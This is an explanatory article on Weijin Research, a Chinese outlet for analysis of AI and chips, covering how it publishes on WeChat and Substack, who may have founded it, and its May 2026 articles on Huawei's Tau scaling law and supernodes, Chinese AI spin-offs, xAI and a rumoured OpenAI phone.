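# Weijin Research (未尽研究), a Chinese outlet for AI analysis

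## What Weijin Research is, who runs it and how it publishes

Weijin Research (未尽研究) is a Chinese outlet that publishes analysis of artificial intelligence, computer chips and energy technology. Its articles appear first on WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app. Since about mid-2025 it has also published an English edition on Substack, an American newsletter platform. The Chinese name joins 未尽 (wèijìn), "not yet exhausted" or "unfinished", to 研究, "research". Chinese speakers know 未尽 from set phrases such as 未尽事宜, the matters a contract leaves open, and 意犹未尽, which describes someone who leaves a good conversation wanting more. The English edition leaves the name untranslated.

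According to *Weijin Research*, a June 2026 entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, the tagline of that edition offers an understanding of "China's technology and energy transformation through industrial logic". The entry doesn't define industrial logic. Judging by the five latest headlines, it means explaining a technology through the companies that make it: how they design their products, how they organise themselves, and which rivals they threaten. Two of the five articles are about Huawei's chips and computers, and one is about Chinese companies spinning off their AI units. The other two are about the American firms xAI and OpenAI, so the outlet covers more than the tagline suggests. None of the five headlines is about energy.

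### Publishing inside WeChat

Weijin Research publishes on WeChat through an Official Account (公众号), a channel inside the app. WeChat has more than 1.3 billion users, according to *Why every China watcher must be on WeChat* in Pearls and Irritations, and people in China use it for much of what people elsewhere do by email and text message. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, from the English-language Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, likens Official Accounts to a Substack within WeChat. Anyone can open one, and ministries, state and independent news media, companies and individual writers all use the same format. The word "official" therefore doesn't imply endorsement, and Pearls and Irritations calls it a misleading translation and uses "WeChat blogs" instead.

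When a reader follows an account, its new articles appear in a feed or folder in the app. Some accounts post every day. Readers also share articles in private chats, in groups of up to 500 members, and on Moments, a feed that only a user's own contacts see. This sharing can take an article far beyond the account's subscribers, mostly out of public view.

Weijin Research's WeChat articles are hard to find from outside China. WeChat keeps its content behind a login, and according to Pearls and Irritations, services such as Google, Bing, Baidu and ChatGPT do not index it. Sogou, a search engine in which Tencent invested, has partial access. Some WeChat articles briefly appeared in Google and Bing results in late 2021, until Tencent closed the loophole. An open web search will therefore find little of Weijin Research's Chinese work, which is only weak evidence that the outlet has published little.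 Readers who can get into the app can translate the full text of an article with a button above it, though according to ChinaTalk the translation is much worse than ChatGPT's.

WeChat sometimes fails to deliver a link, a sentence or a file, and the sender never learns what triggered the block. Editors also censor articles themselves. ChinaTalk documents a case from 36Kr, a business and technology outlet that it compares to TechCrunch. 36Kr ran a Chinese translation of Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk article on why Americans build AI girlfriends and the Chinese make AI boyfriends. When Qian compared the two versions, she found that the translation left out the comparison of American and Chinese regulatory worries and a passage on the Chinese app Talkie as a possible threat to American national security. It also omitted the section that tied Beijing's interest in AI boyfriends to falling birth rates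 and to the government's past use of the label "leftover women", and changed "inside the Great Firewall" to "inside the Great Wall".

Qian guessed that some of these cuts were political and that others only shortened a long article. Cuts alone usually don't show why they were made. Weijin Research's articles can't even be checked for cuts in this way, because the Chinese text is the original and there is no earlier public version to compare it with. Some caution would not be surprising, since chips are a national cause in China, and ChinaTalk observes that the tone of many chip-focused outlets at times reflects the geopolitical tension around the industry. But if an article on Huawei omits an awkward matter, a reader cannot tell whether the writer thought it unimportant, lacked the facts, or left it out to keep the article online.

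Comments would help here, but WeChat restricts them. Only users with accounts registered in China can comment under an article, and moderators filter what they write. Popular articles can still draw hundreds of comments, but ChinaTalk considers the frequent restrictions a drawback of the whole system. It sends readers who want more context to other sites, including Zhihu, a question-and-answer forum where it found engineers from the AI company Moonshot discussing its Kimi model. The restrictions hurt technical analysis because an engineer who spots an error in a chip's specifications may be unable to point it out under the article.

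WeChat articles also circulate outside the app as screenshots, translations and reprints. One reprint is *兰德报告揭示中国光刻机预测分歧* ("RAND report reveals split in forecasts on Chinese lithography machines"), which Huxiu, a Chinese business site on the open web, ran on 10 June 2026. The analysis came from another WeChat account, 心智观察所. Huxiu credited the account, linked to the original and added a four-part summary above the text.

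### The English edition

Weijin Research reaches readers outside WeChat through its own Substack newsletter. In June 2026, the third-party newsletter aggregator Reletter listed 23 issues, all free, and put the newsletter's age at about a year. It also gave the frequency as "twice weekly", which cannot be the average, since 23 issues in a year is about one every sixteen days. The label may reflect a busier period, although even the five latest posts are spread over some weeks.

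Each of those five posts opens with a note giving the Chinese title and date of the original WeChat article. All five originals date from May 2026. Three of the posts are labelled "translated and lightly adapted" for English speakers, and the other two "translated and adapted". English readers also get the analysis late. Two posts went up on about the same day, from Chinese originals of 13 May and 25 May, so the earlier article took at least about twelve days to appear in English. It is unclear how much of the Chinese output is translated, since Reletter has no count of the WeChat articles.

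The adaptation shows in the headlines. An article from late May covers Huawei's supernodes, groups of AI chips linked so tightly that they work as one computer. Its Chinese title translates roughly as "Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend supernodes: self-reliant AI has stood up". The English title, "Supernodes are the New Paradigm of Computing Architecture: Huawei", drops the patriotic tone and attributes the claim to Huawei. The title of an article on Huawei's Tau scaling law, a proposal to measure chip progress by shorter signal delay instead of smaller transistors, changed in a similar way. The Chinese title is about how to understand the law, and the English version adds "(says Huawei)". Editors change headlines more freely than the rest of an article, so the body text may well stay closer to the Chinese. Still, anyone who quotes the English edition as evidence of what Chinese readers are being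 told should check the original first.

### The founder

The newsletter's short author profile is written in the first person singular and gives no name. According to it, the author founded Weijin Research, researches "emerging and scaling up technologies in China", and "was a business and tech journalist".

The outlet is usually linked to Zhou Jiangong (周健工), a journalist and former media executive, but the connection is unconfirmed. The profile fits him, but it would also fit many other people who have left Chinese business journalism. The public record in English also lacks the year the Chinese account opened, the number of people who work on it and its source of income. Reletter gives the age of the newsletter, and the WeChat account may be much older. The English edition has only free issues, so it earns nothing from subscriptions, and it is unclear whether the Chinese side earns anything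 from advertising, events or paid research.

Zhou's career is easier to follow, at least up to 2016. In March of that year the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business leaders on the Chinese island of Hainan, posted a short biography, *ZHOU Jiangong* (2016), which lists him as chief executive of China Business Network, a financial and business media group in Shanghai. Before that he was editor-in-chief of the Chinese edition of *Forbes* and founded its website, forbeschina.com. He had also worked as a consultant with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. He has a master's degree in international politics from Peking University and another, with a concentration in international finance, from the School of Advanced International Studies at Johns Hopkins University. The biography gives no dates for the earlier posts. Speakers tend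 to supply such texts themselves, so it is a fair guide to which jobs Zhou held but not to how well he did them.

China Business Network was a large media group when Zhou ran it. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had agreed to invest 1.2 billion yuan (about $193 million) in the group. FoodTalks' *Lei Huang*, a conference page on one of the group's managers, dates the deal to June 2015. The partners wanted to provide financial news and data analysis together, and Tsinghua University's *Professor SHI Anbin Comments upon Alibaba-CBN Merger into Chinese version of Bloomberg* compares the plan to Bloomberg, the American company that sells financial data alongside its journalism. Shi, a journalism professor, thought Alibaba had picked the right target among the many media organisations hoping for its investment.

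If Zhou founded Weijin Research, its founder has edited a business magazine, seen a Washington think tank from the inside, and run a newsroom when its owners wanted analysis as well as news. That background would partly explain the kind of writing Weijin Research publishes. The Boao biography doesn't help confirm that he is the founder, because it is ten years old and doesn't mention Weijin Research.

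### Analysis, news and corporate research

Weijin Research can be called "think-tank-style" because it interprets material that is already public, whereas a news report passes on what happened and who said what. When Huawei announced the Tau scaling law in May 2026, Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore’s Law in Chip Industry* relayed the explanation of Huawei's He Tingbo that the company's Kirin phone chips had reached a saturation stage and that LogicFolding, a design that stacks logic circuits in two layers, offered a way past it. Weijin Research interpreted the same announcement. Such analysis needs no scoop or access to the company, and its value depends on its reasoning.

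The article that Huxiu reprinted, from another account, is a good example of the genre. It discusses a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that asked two groups whether China could mass-produce its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Six experts gave a 25% chance for the older type, known as DUV, by 2026, and 10% for the most advanced type, EUV, by 2030. Eighty ordinary forecasters gave 37% and 45%. The article agrees with the experts on the engineering, since a prototype is still a long way from a production machine, but argues that RAND asked the wrong question. China already owns hundreds of DUV machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and can use them to make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times. On this view, the important question is how many such chips the existing machines can make. The argument doesn't depend on inside information,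 and a reader can check each step.

Corporate research institutes also write analysis. The Alibaba Research Institute, the company's in-house think tank, publishes on the uses, safety and governance of AI and carries speeches by Alibaba's chief executive. ChinaTalk advises treating its findings with caution because Alibaba owns it. Tencent's institute leans towards social science and runs an annual survey of what the Chinese public thinks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or code), which a small outlet would find hard to match. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body under the industry ministry, is useful mainly as a sign of what officials in Beijing are paying attention to.

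Weijin Research has no known parent of either sort. As far as anyone can tell, it is free of the conflict of interest that Alibaba's researchers have when they write about AI, but it also lacks the data and staff that such an owner provides. Its independence is only presumed, though. Think tanks usually list their researchers, and often their funders, so that readers can allow for possible bias. The English edition of Weijin Research lists neither, so the term "think tank" describes its writing better than it describes the institution.

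## Five articles of May 2026 on chips and AI companies

Weijin Research published its five articles on Huawei, the Chinese spin-offs, xAI and OpenAI between 5 and 28 May 2026. The public record, as listed by Reletter, gives only their titles, dates and opening words, which are not enough to establish what Weijin argued. The subjects are much better documented, and other analysts took positions on most of them during 2026. A reader with access to WeChat can compare Weijin's articles with that evidence.

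### The Tau scaling law

Weijin published its 25 May article on the day Huawei announced the law, before most of the outside criticism appeared. He Tingbo, who chairs Huawei's scientist committee and runs its semiconductor business, announced the law at an engineering conference in Shanghai, according to Lin's *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law*.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades chipmakers kept pace with it mainly by making transistors smaller. In *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, He Tingbo argues that shrinking them is no longer economical, because designing a leading chip now costs more than a billion dollars and the cost per transistor at the most advanced level has stopped falling. She proposes that engineers instead try to reduce a single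 measure of delay, τ, at every scale from the switching of one transistor to a job running across a data centre. The job takes about a trillion times as long as the switching.

The time constant τ is a standard quantity in electronics. A transistor has to charge a wire to send a signal down it, and the time this takes is roughly the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, or τ = RC. Both grow with length, so without amplifiers, a wire twice as long has four times the delay. Engineers put amplifiers along long wires so that delay grows more nearly in proportion to length, but the amplifiers take up space and use power. With or without them, shortening the wires makes a chip faster without shrinking its transistors.

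LogicFolding, Huawei's two-layer design, shortens the wires. Vertical connections join the layers, so circuits from opposite ends of a block can sit one above the other. If a block folds perfectly in half, its sides and the wires that cross it become about 29% shorter, which halves the delay of a plain wire.

Folding also raises density, because each square millimetre now holds two layers. According to Huawei, conventional improvements raised its chips' density from 126 million to 155 million transistors per square millimetre over three years, an increase of 23%. LogicFolding then raised it to 238 million in one step, a further 54%. At the earlier pace of about 7% a year, that would have taken about six years. The slow earlier pace fits the saturation that Yicai Global reported. But 54% is well short of the doubling that a perfect fold would bring, and further gains get harder because doubling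 again would require four layers.

Huawei aims to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nanometre process by 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) points out that mass-producing 1.4 nm chips would defy the industry consensus that chips of 5 nm or better need ASML's EUV machines. Huawei claims only equivalent density, however. A chip with several layers can match the transistor count of a 1.4 nm chip even if its transistors are much larger. The layered chip would not necessarily match the 1.4 nm chip in speed, energy use or cost, since smaller transistors tend to need less energy to switch and every extra layer adds manufacturing steps.

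According to Evertiq's *Huawei proposes Tau Scaling Law as successor to Moore's Law* (2026), Huawei also cites a track record of 381 chips that it designed on Tau principles and mass-produced over the past six years. It named the Kirin phone chips due in autumn 2026 as the first with LogicFolding, so none of the 381 used the technique behind the 54% jump. They show that Huawei has been working on delay for some time, as any chip designer has. Evertiq also cautioned that the law was Huawei's own framework, without independent validation or adoption by the wider industry.

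On 4 June the chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson went further, writing in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that "there's little new here" and raising heat, cost and design tools as problems (Hutcheson, 2026). The piece is partly a polemic against people who play up every Chinese advance, but its engineering point is sound. Chip designers were working to reduce wire delay long before Huawei gave that work a name, and Nvidia's own roadmap includes a chip with stacked logic.

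Other analysts thought the lack of novelty mattered less. A Chinese newspaper collected several foreign reactions on 29 May under the headline *高端光刻机没用了？* ("Are high-end lithography machines useless now?"). Among them, He Hui of the research firm Omdia called Huawei's approach a practical way to improve performance with limited access to advanced manufacturing. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group said Huawei had summed up an engineering strategy as a law. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein suggested it might be "another DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese company whose model startled the industry in early 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the law was no threat to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to DIGITIMES Asia. Huang is not a neutral observer, because Nvidia buys its chips from TSMC and competes with Huawei.

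Triolo's description of it as a sensible programme under a grand name seems the fairest. Whether it works depends on the folded chip, and above all on heat. At Huawei's density, the same number of transistors takes up 35% less area, so the chip has to use 35% less power just to keep the heat per square millimetre constant. Shorter wires alone can't save that much, because the energy used to charge a wire falls in proportion to its length, here by about a fifth. Lower voltage can save the rest, because a circuit with shorter delays reaches the old speed at a lower voltage, and energy falls with the square of the voltage.

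He Tingbo answered the objection in September with *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, which argues that moving signals around a chip uses most of its energy, and that measurements on the new Kirin turned the worry about heat "upside down". According to the paper's listing on ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server, she compared power and temperature at equal performance on the chip's general, graphics and AI processors. That comparison favours folding, because the whole gain goes to lower power. A phone maker that ran the chip faster would lose some of that reduction. The measurements are Huawei's own, as are the production data she added to her main paper in July. An outside laboratory could check both by buying a phone, logging its temperature during an hour of heavy use, and then cutting through the chip to measure its density.

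### Supernodes and weaker chips

LogicFolding will reach Huawei's AI chips much later than its phones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, puts the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Feynman, Nvidia's chip with stacked logic. Until then, Huawei has to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which is the purpose of the supernodes in Weijin's article of 28 May. The article's Chinese title names both of Huawei's processor families, Kunpeng for general computing and Ascend for AI.

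A large language model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so operators split it across many. Each chip works on its share, sends its results to the others and waits for theirs. Adding chips shortens the work but not the waiting, which soon cancels the gain in an ordinary cluster, where data has to pass through network equipment and several layers of software. A supernode reduces the waiting. Tao (2026) explains in *China's AI compute* that it joins the machines with fast, specialised links and gives them unified memory addressing. A chip can then read data in another machine's memory much as it reads its own, so adding chips remains worthwhile well beyond the point where it would stop helping in an ordinary cluster.

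Huawei's earlier supernode shows the size of the effect. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of SemiAnalysis compared that system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They estimated that one Ascend has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell, so 384 Ascends are worth 128 Blackwells, or 1.8 times Nvidia's 72, before any losses in communication. They located Huawei's advantage in the networking, optics and software, and found that its system did 2.6 times less computing per watt than Nvidia's. Huawei's customer therefore pays for more than four times the electricity to get 1.8 times the computing, a trade that makes more sense in China, where power is abundant.

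The newer system, the Atlas 950, was shown at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Huawei had presented the product line in Barcelona in March (Li, 2026, *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*), but *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) describes Shanghai as the first display of the physical machine. The Atlas 950 links 1,024 chips and performs 1 exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations a second) in the 8-bit number format FP8, and 2 exaFLOPS in the coarser 4-bit format FP4.

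The FP8 figure works out to about one petaFLOPS for each of the 1,024 chips. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On paper, the whole machine equals about 500 H100s. The per-chip figure fits less well with the estimate of a third of a Blackwell, which Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* repeated just before the show. Both estimates could describe the same chip only if Blackwell were one and a half times as fast as the H100, but Nvidia's gain between the two generations was larger. The one-third figure probably belongs to the older 910C, in which case it overstates the Atlas 950's performance.

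Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told Yicai that Ascend chips still lagged behind Nvidia's, but that supernodes and clusters made the company confident. In September 2025, Xu said the Atlas 950 would deliver 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's forthcoming NVL144 (Zhang, 2025). Xu also announced an Atlas 960 for 2027 with nearly 15,500 chips in each supernode, about fifteen times as many as the machine in Shanghai. Zhang noted that independent verification was limited. The phrase "new paradigm" in Weijin's English headline goes back to the subtitle of Xu's keynote that September, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), eight months before Weijin's article.

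Other Chinese companies have since taken up the idea. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major computing vendor at the Shanghai conference exhibited a supernode. The computer maker Sugon displayed a cluster of 100,000 AI cards, all made in China. Yang also lists systems from the telecoms company ZTE and the chip designer MetaX. But according to Sinolytics, the consultancy where Tao works, only a few vendors had deployed supernodes commercially at scale, and many were still at the prototype stage. Tao calls supernodes "a workaround, not a cure", because China still needs better manufacturing, packaging and software.

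Demand is harder to judge. In February, *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* (Liu, 2026) listed insufficient demand, complexity and high cost as obstacles to large-scale use. In July, Dong Longfei of the chip company Moore Threads told Yang that demand for computing exceeded supply. Dong sells the hardware, and a general shortage of computing doesn't mean that customers want it in this expensive form. Still, between February and July, models grew and handled longer texts, and both changes favour machines with a large shared memory.

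The supply of chips is a harder limit to overcome. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that Huawei's chips will trail by three to four years until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Supernodes worsen the shortage because a company that needs three chips to do the work of one also needs more memory and factory capacity. In its Chinese headline, Weijin declares that self-reliant AI "has stood up", which is a defensible description of what Chinese engineers can build but premature given how few chips they can make.

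### Spin-offs, a merger and a phone

Huawei designs the chips, links them together and sells the finished machine. This is vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of making and selling a product. The other three articles are about companies that were changing which stages they handled themselves.

The article of 13 May is about Kling, the video-generation model of the short-video company Kuaishou, and Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the search company Baidu. The Chinese title calls their spin-offs an AI-driven "stress test" of vertical integration. The English title, "An AI Boom Fit To Crack Vertical Integration", is more dramatic, because a stress test can be passed. A chip unit inside Baidu has a guaranteed customer and can design for Baidu's own models. As a separate company, it can raise money from outside investors, and Baidu's rivals may be more willing to buy from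 it. But if Baidu kept control of Kunlunxin and went on buying most of its chips, the two would still be integrated in practice. The share of Kunlunxin's sales that go to outside customers would therefore be a better measure of vertical integration than the listing.

In February 2026 Elon Musk merged the AI company xAI into the rocket company SpaceX. His reasoning became the headline of Condon and O'Brien (2026), *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*. In April SpaceX announced a deal with Cursor, a start-up whose software writes code, and signalled that it meant to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s AI pivot promises the stars. Could it cost NASA the moon?* puts that price at more than twice NASA's annual budget and about as much as SpaceX could raise from the stock-market listing it planned for June.

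The Chinese title of Weijin's 7 May article describes xAI, the company that wanted to "understand the universe", as having disappeared into SpaceX. The future of xAI's Grok models was in doubt that week because SpaceX had just made a surprising deal with its competitor Anthropic. In *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, Krietzberg (2026) asked whether xAI was leaving the race to build the most advanced models and becoming a "neocloud", a business that rents out AI chips. Two months later, Grok 4.5 was in the news (Thompson, *xAI*, entry of 9 July). So xAI no longer existed as a separate company, but its work on models had continued. One new version is only modest evidence about the long run, since work on it may have begun before the merger.

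The article of 5 May examines whether an OpenAI phone could exploit Apple's "innovator's dilemma". The business scholar Clayton Christensen used this term to describe how well-run companies keep improving the product their best customers pay for and neglect a newer one that looks worse or earns less, until the newer one is good enough to take the market. Apple would be in that position if people stopped opening apps and let an AI agent book, buy and reply for them. Apple earns money from apps, so it has a reason to hold such an agent back, while OpenAI has no app business to protect.

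The phone was a rumour. A week before Weijin's article, MacDailyNews' *OpenAI secretly developing an Agentic AI smartphone to take on iPhone, Android* (2026) relayed claims by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who named MediaTek, Qualcomm and Luxshare as partners and expected production in 2028. TechInsights' *OpenAI's Smartphone Push* (2026) described the prospects as "Bold Vision, Brutal Headwinds", gave 2027 as the target, and named the design firm of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, as a partner.

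Gizmodo's *OpenAI revolutionary AI gadget is a phone* argues against the dilemma. More than 1.5 billion iPhones are in use, and Apple could turn hundreds of millions of them into agent phones with one software update. Phones already hold the messages, photos and accounts that an agent needs. If so, the agent is an improvement to Apple's existing product, and Christensen's theory predicts that incumbents usually win such contests. The argument depends on Apple delivering a Siri that works as advertised, which it had failed to do for two years. OpenAI had troubles too. By July, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini, 2026) was placing the hardware project at the centre of a battle for the company's future.

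## The annual generative-AI reports, writing on policy, and readership

Weijin Research may publish annual reports on generative AI, but no accessible source confirms a title, a date, or a forecast that could be checked against later events.

### Policy

The outlet's writing on policy is only slightly easier to assess. None of the five articles from May 2026 has a title about Chinese regulation, American export controls, open models or AI safety. The closest is the supernode article, whose Chinese title is about self-reliant AI. Technological self-reliance is a goal of the Chinese government, but the title mentions it in connection with a Huawei product. Export controls are part of the background to both Huawei articles, and Weijin may well discuss them in the text. According to Reletter, the piece on Kling and Kunlunxin opens with a market capitalisation, which suggests an investor's perspective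 more than a regulator's.

Five titles put only a rough upper limit on how often Weijin covers policy. If half of its articles were about policy, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of five picked at random covered it. If a fifth were, the chance would be about one in three. Policy is probably not the outlet's main subject, though it could be a regular one. Even that is a little too confident, because the five come from a single month, when Huawei made a major announcement, and Weijin chose them for English speakers. The 18 earlier issues of the English edition would give a better idea.

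Other newsletters did write about policy that month. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, a weekly that translates Chinese writing on AI into English, Ding covered AI surveillance in Chinese universities and what he called Anthropic's "dogma" on competition between the United States and China.

### Readership and reputation

ChinAI is also one of the likelier places for English-speaking policy readers to find Weijin's work. Its premise is that the people who know most about many of the questions it covers are Chinese people writing in Chinese. It translates work from independent publishers, known in Chinese as "self-media", as well as government documents, think tanks and the traditional press. None of its issue titles from late April to early June 2026 names Weijin Research, but this is weak evidence that ChinAI didn't use Weijin's work, because the titles usually give the subject and not the source.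 For example, the early June issue is about what CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, can do for China's independent computing capacity. It appeared soon after Weijin's supernode article and covers a related subject, but the title doesn't show whose analysis Ding used.

ChinaTalk's guide to AI accounts on WeChat doesn't name Weijin Research either. The guide is unfinished and community-made, so the omission may only mean that nobody has suggested the outlet yet.

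Reletter, a directory for people who want to advertise in newsletters or pitch to their writers, lists Weijin, but the listing is not a recommendation. Only paying users can see subscriber numbers, and Weijin's would cover only the English edition. For the Chinese articles, WeChat is a better source because it shows how many times people have opened each article, up to a cap of 100,000.

A credited reprint on a site such as Huxiu, a citation in a research paper, or an invitation for the founder to speak as the head of Weijin Research would suggest that specialists take the outlet seriously. Any of these would be better evidence than a large audience, but there is no confirmed example of one. Most would be in Chinese and hard to find from outside China.

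General technology readers and policy readers would also want different things from the English edition. Weijin's articles on xAI and an OpenAI phone compete with plenty of other English coverage, but its Huawei articles have less competition. They give policy analysts one Chinese outlet's explanation of the company's plans, in one case from the day of the announcement, which is useful even if the engineering claims turn out to be wrong. The May titles would offer little help to analysts who want to know what Beijing will regulate next or how Chinese laboratories handle safety.
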